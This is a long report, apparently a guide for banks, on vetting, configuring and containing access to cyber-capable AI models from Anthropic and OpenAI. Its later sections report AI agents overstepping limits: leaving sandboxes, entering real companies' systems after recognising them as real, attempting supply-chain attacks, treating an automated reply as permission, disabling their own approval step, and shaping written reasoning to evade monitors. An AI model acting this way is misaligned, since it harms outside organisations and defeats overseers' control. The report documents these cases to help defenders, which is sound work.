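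The requirements for wider access to Mythos are less clear. In August Anthropic said it was expanding access through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", concentrating on organisations that protect critically important infrastructure and meet "strict security control requirements". The announcement did not list those requirements or name the government bodies. The October controls for Specialized Access are the best available guide, because Glasswing members are moving to that tier, but the requirements for wider access may differ.

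The government can also restrict the models themselves. In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that the federal government was still restricting Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, and took this as a sign that officials were wary of making the technology widely available. Even a bank with excellent security could therefore have to wait for a government decision about the model rather than the bank.

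OpenAI's suitability checks have no published minimum standard for devices, background checks, storage of output or response to a leak. Neither developer's programme guide sets a deadline for reviewing an approved bank again.

### Four kinds of evidence

An attestation takes little effort, and it gives the bank a reason to check its controls before someone signs. But the person who signs may be honestly mistaken. In a hypothetical example, 100 banks honestly attest to the six controls for Red Team Access, and each statement has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the errors are independent, only about 74 banks have all six controls (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74), and the other 26 have at least one gap. In practice the errors would probably cluster in badly run banks, so fewer banks would have gaps, but some would have several.

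A questionnaire still relies on the bank's own answers, but its questions are specific enough that the bank is less likely to get them wrong by accident. For example, "Which accounts can log in without a security key?" is a better question than "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" because someone at the bank has to check before answering.

A SOC 2 Type II report is an independent accountant's assessment of whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside body audits a company before certifying it. Both audits cover only the parts of the company within their stated scope.

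In direct testing, the developer or a firm it hires tries the controls, for example by sending staff a fake login page. This gives the strongest evidence about whatever the testers try, but it is slow and could disrupt a working bank. The costs in this comparison are rough judgements:

| Evidence | Cost to the bank | Strength | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Hours | Weak | Anthropic and OpenAI |
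| Questionnaire | Days | Moderate if the questions are specific | Both ask about security work; neither has published a full security questionnaire |
| Independent audit report | Little if the bank has one, otherwise months of work and a large fee | Fairly strong within its scope | Anthropic accepts one for Red Team Access but does not insist on it |
| Direct testing | Weeks for a full test | Strong for what it covers | Both check some settings on their own platforms |

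Anthropic asks applicants only to attest to their security controls, although Help Net Security wrote that they must "provide proof of the security controls". Anthropic does require proof of other things, such as the existence of a security programme. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access can prove that its bank has such a programme with an ISO certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for at least a year, or the cybersecurity section of the bank's latest annual report. These options are far from equal, because a listed bank usually has an annual report already, and the cybersecurity section is the bank's own description of itself.

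Neither developer's guide mentions testing the bank's own systems. The developers' platform checks are reliable but narrow. Anthropic's Console can detect an API key that lasts too long, and OpenAI verifies a bank's security setup before GPT-6 Cyber will work, but neither check would reveal that a tester keeps exploits on a home computer.

### A review of Bank A

Suppose that Bank A wants Red Team Access for ten of its 50 security staff and Defense Access for the other 40. The 12 contractors also test its systems, so under Anthropic's rules their firm has to apply separately. The review still has to include them, because they will receive the model's findings in order to check the repairs. A thorough reviewer might ask six questions:

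| Question | Acceptable evidence | Finding that should delay approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who administers the account? | A current list from the account, compared with staff records | A shared login, or an administrator who has left |
| How do staff log in? | The written policy and a live demonstration, including what happens when someone loses a security key | Any way in that needs only a password or a code |
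| Where does the output go? | A list of storage places and of who can open each one | Exploits or unpatched flaws in a system open to most staff |
| Which contractors are involved? | Names, contract, device records and the firm's own approval | Personal laptops, or contractors borrowing staff logins |
| How would the bank notice a leak? | Records of a recent drill, with times | Nobody who can cut off access at night |
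| Who would tell the developer? | A named contact and deputy, and a matching duty in the contractors' contract | No deadline for the contractors to report a leak |

In this invented case, the list shows nine administrators. Three work only on the chatbot, and a fourth left the bank in the spring. Removing all four takes an afternoon, but approval should wait until the bank has done it, because the former employee might otherwise be able to give himself access.

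All 50 staff at Bank A have hardware security keys, so the bank can truthfully attest to phishing-resistant MFA. During the demonstration, the reviewer asks what happens when somebody loses a key and learns that the help desk resets the login for a caller who gives a staff number and a date of birth. A thief could therefore get around the keys by phoning the help desk. An attestation and most questionnaires would have missed this weakness.

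Seven of the contractors use laptops that Bank A manages, and five use their own firm's laptops. If the firm applied for access itself, its laptops might satisfy Anthropic's requirement for organisation-controlled devices. But Bank A cannot see what is on them or wipe them if one goes missing, so it should keep its findings off those five until the firm shows how it protects them.

The worst problem is that the contract gives the firm 72 hours to report a leak. Bank A's procedure then allows a day to investigate before anyone calls the developer. If a thief steals a week-long API key on the day the bank creates it, the developer may hear about it four days later, when the key is still valid for three more days. Bank A should shorten the firm's deadline to a few hours and allow its night staff to cut off access before investigating.

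The reviewer should withhold both tiers until Bank A has fixed the faults with its administrators and help desk, because those faults affect everyone. After that, the 40 staff could have Defense Access while the bank renegotiates the contract. Some findings should not delay approval. For example, if Bank A's ISO certificate expires in two months and the next audit is already scheduled, the reviewer can make a note to check that the certificate is renewed.

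### How a review can miss the weak point

Even a good review goes out of date. By the following spring, three of Bank A's testers may have left and the bank may have bought a small lender with its own computers. Anthropic lets an administrator add people to an approved team without a new application. Everyone added must meet the tier's security requirements, but Anthropic has to trust the bank for things like background checks.

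Members admitted earlier may also be subject to older rules. Anthropic said in October that existing CVP customers would keep their current access and the security requirements that came with it. The Glasswing members it exempted from reapproval include JPMorganChase, which joined in April, before Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 existed. A developer could address this by repeating the review every year and after a merger, a change of contractor or the release of a much more capable model. An administrator list that no longer matches the staff records would be an early sign that the last review is out of date.

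A review can also cover the wrong office. Suppose six of Bank A's ten testers work in a foreign office that still uses the login system of a bank that Bank A took over. Bank A submits a genuine ISO certificate that covers only the head office. Anthropic requires a separate application for each Claude account, which would help if the foreign office had its own account. If it shares the main account, the reviewer would notice the gap only by comparing the certificate's scope with where the testers work.

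Suppliers are easy to miss because the bank fills in the form. The unapproved access in April 2026 also involved a contractor. Making testing firms apply separately helps, but Anthropic mainly requires them to prove their competence. Credit for discovering a vulnerability, for example, doesn't show how a firm stores the flaws it finds. Anthropic relies largely on attestation for the firm's own security, and says a firm that serves clients must also confirm six security commitments. Other suppliers, such as the company that runs Bank A's help desk, may never apply.

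### Whether a regulated bank needs less scrutiny

A bank could reasonably object that its supervisors already examine its security. Supervisors can demand documents, question staff and return to check whether the bank has fixed a problem. A developer that aims to decide in two days or two weeks can't match that. Duplicate reviews also take time, and the bank's security flaws remain unfixed in the meantime. Anthropic accepts part of this argument by letting operators of critical infrastructure use a "sector security obligation" as proof of their security programme. A bank would presumably cite the rules it has to follow.

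Being subject to security rules does not show that a bank follows them. Supervisors generally keep their findings confidential, so the developer cannot tell a bank with a clean record from one they have criticised for years.

Supervisors also focus mainly on the bank's customers and its ability to keep operating. If someone used Bank A's account to write an exploit against a hospital, the bank's payments would continue and no depositor would lose money. The exploit would harm the hospital, which the bank's supervisor has no duty to protect. The last examination may also have happened before the bank had the model, and may not have covered the contractors' firm.

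Supervision is therefore a good reason for a shorter review. A developer could accept that a regulated bank has a security programme, a responsible board and a plan for emergencies, and ask only about what affects the model. For Bank A, those are the six questions above, most of which it could answer within days from records it should already have.

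## Limiting access to approved people, projects and models

After OpenAI approves Bank A, staff still get the same refusals until someone at the bank turns on the Daybreak controls, which are all off by default. Most Anthropic products work the same way. The approval limits what Bank A may turn on, and the bank's administrators decide which people and programs get access. Even after a careful review, an administrator's mistake can give access to the wrong person or program.

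### What each tier unlocks

At OpenAI, the effect of a tier depends on the model. OpenAI currently lists these combinations:

| Model | No Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
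| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception is that staff who have only Blue can also get fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra if their company has approval for Red. Blue may therefore allow more at a large bank than at a small one. OpenAI's set-up guide doesn't mention this, so a bank should test what its Blue users can do.

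OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. The separate approval may not last long, because OpenAI plans to extend the model to all Red customers within weeks, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

In OpenAI's internal test of August 2026, results differed widely between access tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 per cent of the advanced requests, against 1.5 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 per cent for Sol with Blue. The choice of model also matters within Red, since the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3 per cent. OpenAI published one example in which only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped a user who asked for a Mac program that would get past the system's password store and decrypt Chrome's cookies.

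The test counted responses whether or not the answers worked, and it used only requests that models tend to refuse. It therefore doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work such as analysing malware, where the filters that Blue removes may be the main obstacle. OpenAI wrote the requests and ran the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of requests.

A newer comparison measures whether the model completes tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench and failed one, which implies about 20 tasks. GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused them all. Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so its refusals are weak evidence of its skill.

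A bank that tells its board only that it is "approved for Daybreak" leaves out the most important fact, which is whether it has Blue or Red. Its testers might get almost no help with an exploit when using Blue, but might get help nearly every time with Red.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Independent researchers have a stronger case for this complaint than banks do, because individuals can't apply for Red.

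Anthropic instead divides access by which cyber safeguards it relaxes. Every tier of its Cyber Verification Program, including Defense Access, comes with the Mythos models. A bank that says it has Mythos therefore reveals no more about its access than one that says it is approved for Daybreak. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and Anthropic suggests it even for developers who do some security work alongside their main job. A bank can give Red Team Access only to members of the team named in its application. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and keeps its safeguards for other fields, such as biology.

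### Separating the testers from the chatbot

Suppose OpenAI has approved Bank A for both tiers. The bank wants Red for its ten testers and Blue for the other 40 security staff. The 12 contractors get access to neither tier until the bank has settled whether its contract with OpenAI covers them.

An API account at OpenAI can contain several projects, each with its own keys and settings. Bank A's chatbot runs in the default project. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in a default project, so nobody can relax the chatbot's safeguards by accident. The bank creates two projects for internal work, one for Blue and one for Red. Companies once needed a separate API account for this, and some customers may still have one.

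Separate projects prevent customers from reaching the relaxed safeguards through the chatbot. A developer at the bank could still connect a customer product to the new project, although OpenAI forbids this. Other employees may also have access to the project, because a role that applies to the whole account can give someone access to every project in it, according to OpenAI's guidance on permissions. Bank A should check whether anyone on the chatbot team has such a role.

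An owner of the whole API account then switches on the right tier in each project, which the owner of a single project can't do. The change may not take effect for up to 15 minutes. The controls are off by default, so a forgotten project stays safe. But an attacker who takes over an account owner's login could create a new project and turn on Red.

A program that uses the API should also state the tier in each request. With some older models, a request without a tier gets the highest one available. OpenAI says that from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, such a request gets standard safeguards. If Bank A's programs omit the tier, switching models could unintentionally change what the bank's staff can do.

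### Logins for named staff

The API settings don't apply to people who log in through ChatGPT, including those who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that way. A workspace owner has to set up their access separately by leaving Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings, creating one role with Blue and another with Red, and assigning each role to the right people. In Codex, each user must also turn on a Daybreak switch before making a request, so a tester can leave it off to keep the standard safeguards for routine work.

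Roles keep out colleagues who have no reason to use the model, but they can't stop a tester from misusing his own access. They are also easier to grant than to remove. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, a user has a permission if any of his ordinary roles allows it. Suppose a tester moves to the fraud department and the owner takes away his Red role. If he still belongs to the "Security projects" group, which also has Red, he keeps his access.

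Single sign-on, which OpenAI requires for Red, lets Bank A block a departing tester itself, but only if the bank makes single sign-on mandatory. If password login is left on by mistake, people can bypass the bank's system. However, an attacker who controls that system, or persuades the help desk to reset a login, can enter as any of the 50 staff. Single sign-on also doesn't protect API keys, because a program with a key doesn't go through the login page.

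Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check, which links a real person to the account once, from the hardware security key, which protects the account at every later login. The key doesn't help if malware on a tester's laptop takes over a session after he has logged in.

OpenAI's detailed rules on hardware keys apply to individuals. Someone with an individual Blue approval needs at least one physical key, and existing users had until 1 October 2026 to register it. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count, and anyone whose account stops meeting the rules can lose access and have to verify their identity again. OpenAI says that access for organisations follows a separate process. In May OpenAI wrote that defenders with increased access needed phishing-resistant account security, but its current set-up guide for companies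 doesn't specify how staff must log in to the bank's sign-on system. Anthropic's rules on phishing-resistant login do apply to organisations.

Bank A has given hardware keys to all 50 staff. It should still ask whether any of them also has an individual Blue approval on a personal account. OpenAI's rules for individuals would protect that account, but the bank couldn't see it or shut it off.

### API keys and network addresses

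Each OpenAI API key belongs to one project. A criminal who steals the chatbot's key is still subject to the chatbot's ordinary safeguards, even though Bank A has approval for Red. A key from the Red project is far more valuable to him. Someone can also use a Red key to sign in to Codex, where his access depends on the project rather than his role, so one of the 40 Blue staff could borrow one and get around the roles the workspace owner set up. Bank A should give each program its own key and keep keys out of email and shared documents.

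OpenAI requires IP allowlisting by default for GPT-6 Cyber, but how well this protects against stolen keys depends on which addresses are on the list. If all of Bank A's offices reach the internet through one address, a request from that address could come from anywhere in the bank, including the chatbot's server. Bank A would do better to give its testing machines their own address, though an attacker who had already taken over one of those machines would still get through.

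### The same set-up at Anthropic

Workspaces in Anthropic's Console work much like OpenAI's projects, but the bank can't assign the programme to its default workspace. The Console shows which of a workspace's settings the bank still has to fix. A company on the Enterprise plan grants access through custom roles instead, and staff with one of Anthropic's built-in roles don't get access.

If a bank exceeds its seat limit on either of the two upper tiers, every workspace loses access until the number falls back within the limit. Bank A is well below the limit for Red Team Access, because its ten testers and five remaining administrators take up at most 15 of the 75 seats. A much larger bank could cut off its whole team during an attack by adding one person over the limit.

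A very small bank might have Anthropic's Team plan, which can't separate users. If the bank gets Defense Access, so does every user on the plan, including people who don't work on security.

### Testing that access works and fails

Before using the model for real work, Bank A should check that approved staff can access it and that no one else can. OpenAI recommends sending a direct request to the approved model, since some Daybreak models don't appear in the API's model list. An easy question is a poor test because the standard version would answer it too.

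The test needs a request whose outcome depends on the tier. If Bank A used the kind of request in OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol would almost always refuse, whether Blue was on or off. To tell a completion rate of 1.5 per cent from one of 2.0 per cent with reasonable confidence, the bank would need roughly 11,000 requests in each setting. The bank would learn more by asking for something that Blue is meant to allow, such as confirming that a published vulnerability affects a copy of a program on an isolated machine. A tester can repeat that request several times with Blue on and several times with it off.

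The checks for failure are easier to read when the expected result is an error and not a refusal. Bank A could try these:

| Attempt | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| A tester calls GPT-5.6-Cyber from the Red project | It answers | The bank used the wrong project, key or model name |
| Someone makes the same call with the chatbot's key | Error | The chatbot is using a key that belongs to the Red project |
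| One of the 40 Blue staff tries to select GPT-5.6-Cyber | The model is unavailable | A second role or group gives him Red |
| A tester calls GPT-6 Cyber from his home network, if the bank has that model | Error | The allowlist is missing or too broad |
| Someone uses a test account that the bank has just closed, and then a key made for it | Both fail | People who leave keep their access |

The first attempt should have a limited target and a named person to review the result. A refusal doesn't prove that access is missing, because safeguards still apply under Red. OpenAI may also send a risky request to a different model and display a message about it, so the tester should check which model answered.

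Passing these tests shows that the settings worked on the day of testing. Bank A should repeat the tests whenever it changes its login system, adds a project or moves to a new model.

### Access through cloud providers

Many banks use AI models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers inside a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Both Daybreak tiers have been available there since August, but customers still need OpenAI's approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). On Bedrock, the model name determines the tier. One name gives GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue, and another gives GPT-5.6-Cyber. Bank A would have to use AWS permissions to control who can call each model, because the roles and projects it set up earlier are part of OpenAI's own platform. A bank that restricts access only on OpenAI's platform could leave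 the models on Bedrock open to every engineer with broad AWS rights.

By default, Anthropic's programme requires that people can review automated safety flags. Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so only customers with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules can use the programme there. Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, supports all three tiers.

To use Anthropic's programme through a cloud provider, an applicant links the bank's cloud account by running a command that shows they are its administrator. The command doesn't show that the account belongs to the security team. The bank can link more accounts later without a new application. Anthropic mentions a separate switch for added accounts only on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform. On other platforms, linking an account may be enough to give it the relaxed safeguards, so the bank should check who uses an account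 before linking it.

### Stolen accounts and false applicants

In the invented example of identity checks, the developer admitted one false applicant and about 1,930 honest organisations. If each honest organisation has 50 users, there are 96,500 accounts (1,930 × 50). If criminals steal 0.1 per cent of these in a year, they get about 97 accounts (96,500 × 0.001). Stolen accounts would then far outnumber false approvals, even though each account has only a small chance of being stolen.

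The number of organisations is realistic, since OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) refers to thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. But "thousands" suggests an average well below 50 users per organisation. With five users each, there would be 9,650 accounts and about ten thefts a year.

The false applicant is more dangerous than any one thief. He owns his account, so he can add users and satisfy every control in this section with his own sign-on system, hardware key and network address. No honest colleague will notice. A thief at Bank A gets only the access one employee had, and that employee or the bank may notice the theft. If ten of every 50 users have access to Red, so do about 19 of the 97 stolen accounts.

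Even so, there is more to gain from securing logins. If hardware keys prevented nine out of ten thefts, the total would fall from 97 to about ten, while a perfect identity check would remove only one false applicant. Bank A can also reduce its risk by giving access to fewer people. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 4.9 per cent with 50 accounts and 1.0 per cent with ten. These figures assume that thefts are independent, but they often aren't. For example, a help desk that resets logins too easily puts all 50 accounts at risk together.

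### Common errors

Staff soon report a mistake that blocks their work, but nobody complains about having too much access. A bank has to look for most of these errors itself:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong project or account | An approved tester gets standard refusals, or an owner can't find the Daybreak control |
| Shared key | Requests under one key come from several machines, or continue while its owner is on holiday |
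| Leaver keeps access | The account lists someone who is missing from the staff records, or a key outlives its owner's job |
| Too high a tier | Someone with Red does only work that Blue would allow |
| Old set-up still on | Requests continue in a project that the bank thought it had replaced |

If a set-up error stops a tester's key from working, he may borrow a colleague's. The two then share a key, and because it works, neither has a reason to report a problem. OpenAI advises customers with a mismatched set-up to pause testing, correct the project or role, and decide what to do with the old one.

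When people leave, closing their logins may not cancel the keys they created or copied. Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generation models, warns in *Team Management* that a removed member's keys stay active on its platform until someone replaces them. OpenAI's platform may behave differently, so Bank A should check with a test account before anyone leaves.

Giving someone too high a tier is the hardest error to notice, because it doesn't interrupt their work. Bank A could review what each Red user did over the past three months and move anyone who didn't need Red down to Blue. It would have to check every role and group that person belongs to, since any one of them could still grant Red access.

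## Keeping the model within its authorised task

A tester at a bank can have a genuine job, a secure login and the right access tier, and still start a task that ends up reaching someone else's system. Once started, an agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone approving each one.

ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a Melbourne case in which a software developer who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his personal agent whether it could move him up. The agent replied that it already had. While testing what it could do, it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place, and it couldn't undo the change.

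The user was honest and had only asked a question. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from malicious users, and vetting people does not reduce it. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says the risk rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long task with a difficult goal and leaves it unattended. Looking for flaws in a bank's software is often that kind of task.

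### Anthropic's three incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, a Claude model had entered the real systems of one of three outside organisations.

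The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret text on another machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment, but Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in its public products.

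| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It entered a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Its reasoning identified the system as real, but it continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's infrastructure | Its reasoning first described this as unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that everything was simulated |
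| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | It stopped |

Anthropic thinks even the research model should have stopped sooner. The three models were given different exercises, so the comparison is weak evidence that newer models are safer.

In *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, Crosman (2026) describes Anthropic's agents as having broken out of their sandbox, a closed-off environment in which software can run without affecting anything outside. Anthropic says they used a connection that was already open. A bank can find an open connection with a simple test, but the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown flaw, which such a test would have missed.

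Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a reliable estimate of a bank's own risk, because Anthropic reviewed runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and doesn't say in how many the connection worked. The delay in noticing the incidents is more worrying. The earliest date from April, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had detected anything.

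### The British institute's simulations

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, during a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, ITWeb reports. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems in its instructions.

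AISI then built a simulation to measure how often agents do this. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios. Most started partway through a difficult exercise in which every earlier attempt had failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Other AI models simulated the response to every command, so no real system was at risk.

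The most serious outcome was an attempt to plant malicious code in open-source software outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra made such an attempt in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs used up their budget before reaching this stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

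The researchers added one sentence to the instructions for the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. With so few runs, the true rate in those scenarios after the change could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 per cent.

Asking for permission was a poor safeguard. In the original version of those ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The test software always sent the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after identifying the reply as automatic in its reasoning.

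The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often noted signs of a simulation and sometimes gave them as a reason for going ahead. It might be more careful with targets that are plainly real, but it also attacked some that it had earlier described as probably real.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra produced 34 serious flags and Sol produced 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two results could both be right, since Astra may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it has run out of permitted ways to complete a hard task. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability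 across settings.

### Whether the results apply to a bank

How closely the simulations match a bank's conditions depends on the bank's tier and model. A bank using GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue works without the classifiers, in conditions fairly close to AISI's, so the 6.3 per cent figure is more relevant to it. Blue alone seldom relaxes Astra's safeguards, so the 29.2 per cent figure for that model applies mainly to companies with Red, which still have some safeguards in place.

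Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents. That is less reassuring for a bank in the Cyber Verification Program, because Anthropic has relaxed some of those safeguards for it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the remaining safeguards would have blocked the same actions.

A bank's ordinary work should still produce far fewer problems than the simulations. AISI designed its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and a capture-the-flag exercise has only one acceptable result. An agent reviewing payments code can finish by reporting two minor flaws, or none. The tests did not measure how often problems occur in that kind of work.

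Some evidence comes from outside the developers' own tests. In October, a security researcher was evaluating ARTEX, an open-source tool that carries out attacks largely on its own, when the agent left its isolated environment and took customer data from the software company WorkOS. WorkOS accepted that this was unintended, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). According to menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS*, the first confirmed access was on 25 October, it was discovered on 30 October, and nobody has published how the agent got out.

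Disclosures of such cases often lack details. The security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended, and found that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. ITWeb also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found 698 incidents of models acting against their users' intentions or concealing what they had done, in more than 183,000 transcripts that users of commercial models had shared publicly. People may be more likely to share strange transcripts, so this count doesn't give a failure rate either.

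The newest AISI test, reported in December, shows how much damage an agent might do if it strayed into a bank's internal network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route through them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told the models to attack, so the test measures their ability to do so, not whether they follow instructions. The models' safeguards were off, and the simulated company had no security team monitoring the network.

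### What developers require and what they recommend

OpenAI leaves most of the protection around a running agent to the customer:

| Check | Purpose | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keeps the agent away from live systems and the internet | Recommended |
| Written list of targets | Separates permitted systems and actions from all others | The bank may test only systems that it owns or has explicit permission to assess; OpenAI recommends specifying them |
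| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage if the agent ignores the list | Recommended |
| Review of risky actions | Catches an action before it runs | "Strongly" encouraged for users of Codex |
| Named human reviewer | Makes one person responsible for decisions | The onboarding guide instructs the bank to name one before the first job |
| Tested way to stop the job | Ends the work quickly when something goes wrong | Not among the guide's operating rules |

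Anthropic goes further in one respect. For Red Team Access, it requires controls on outbound traffic that do much of what a sandbox does, although a bank only has to attest that they are in place.

Developers have a good reason not to require a sandbox for everything, because Blue also covers incident response, in which staff may have to investigate a live system while an attacker is still inside it. A developer could still require one for exploit development and allow exceptions. OpenAI has applied a firm rule to itself. In August, it announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened security controls.

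### How the checks work

The model runs on the developer's servers, so a bank's sandbox needs a connection to those servers but should have no other outside connection. Staff have to load the tools and software libraries in advance, because an agent that can download them can also reach the rest of the internet.

Before each job, someone who did not build the sandbox should test it by trying to open a public website, the bank's email system and the live payments network from inside it. All three attempts should fail. Even specialists make set-up errors. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one such error, in AISI's December test, gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended.

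An invented example shows how much testing can help. Suppose Bank A runs 200 jobs a year and the agent tries to leave its scope in 2 per cent of them. Without a sandbox, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If the bank builds a new sandbox for each job, and 5 per cent of the sandboxes have a gap that the agent would find, the chance falls to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Testing that catches nine in ten of these gaps cuts the chance to about 2 per cent. If Bank A reuses one sandbox all year, a single gap affects every job until somebody finds it.

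The list of targets should name each permitted system and end with a sentence like AISI's that excludes everything else. The description of the environment also has to be true. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Bank A shouldn't call an environment a simulation unless it has checked that the model can't reach any real systems from it.

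Permissions limit what the agent can do when it doesn't follow the list. Socket reports that in one case in OpenAI's simulation, Astra used a service credential to read Slack messages. In another, it enabled every available action, turned off the approval step, and then scheduled an automation. The agent should therefore have only the credentials the job needs and no way to change its own permissions.

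OpenAI's auto-review mode in Codex assesses actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and can block those that pose a significant risk of destruction. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to use it instead of full-access mode. The bank can add its own rules, such as requiring a person to approve any command that would change a live system. If that person doesn't answer, the system should refuse the request, because an automatic "proceed" could have the same effect as it did in AISI's simulation.

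Reviewers should judge the action itself and not rely on the agent's explanation. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. OpenAI says this could let such models evade monitors that read the reasoning, although most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to try.

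The human reviewer should be someone other than the tester who runs the job, because the tester naturally wants it to finish. The reviewer needs authority to end a job without asking a manager, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. OpenAI also tells customers to keep people involved in high-impact findings and repairs, and to choose a narrow first job.

To stop a job, Bank A should end all of the agent's programs, since some may keep running in the background after the window is closed. It should also cut the sandbox's network connection and cancel the API key and any other credentials the agent had. It should then look for scheduled tasks that could start the work again. The bank should keep the logs as well. In the WorkOS case, investigators identified the source by matching the researcher's records with the company's own.

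Bank A can rehearse a shutdown with a harmless job. The night staff try to end the job without the tester's help, while someone times how long it takes for the last program to stop and the key to be disabled. AISI contained its July incident about an hour after discovering it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the December test took 15.4 hours, so an agent that starts at 6 p.m. could do a similar amount of work by about 9:30 the next morning.

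### Bank A scans its payments system

Suppose that one of Bank A's ten Red testers wants to look for flaws in the program that approves outgoing payments. A colleague agrees to act as reviewer. They build a copy that is realistic enough to test but has no connection to real money:

| Part of the system | Copy into the sandbox | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The current source code and the libraries it needs | Old versions, which may contain forgotten passwords |
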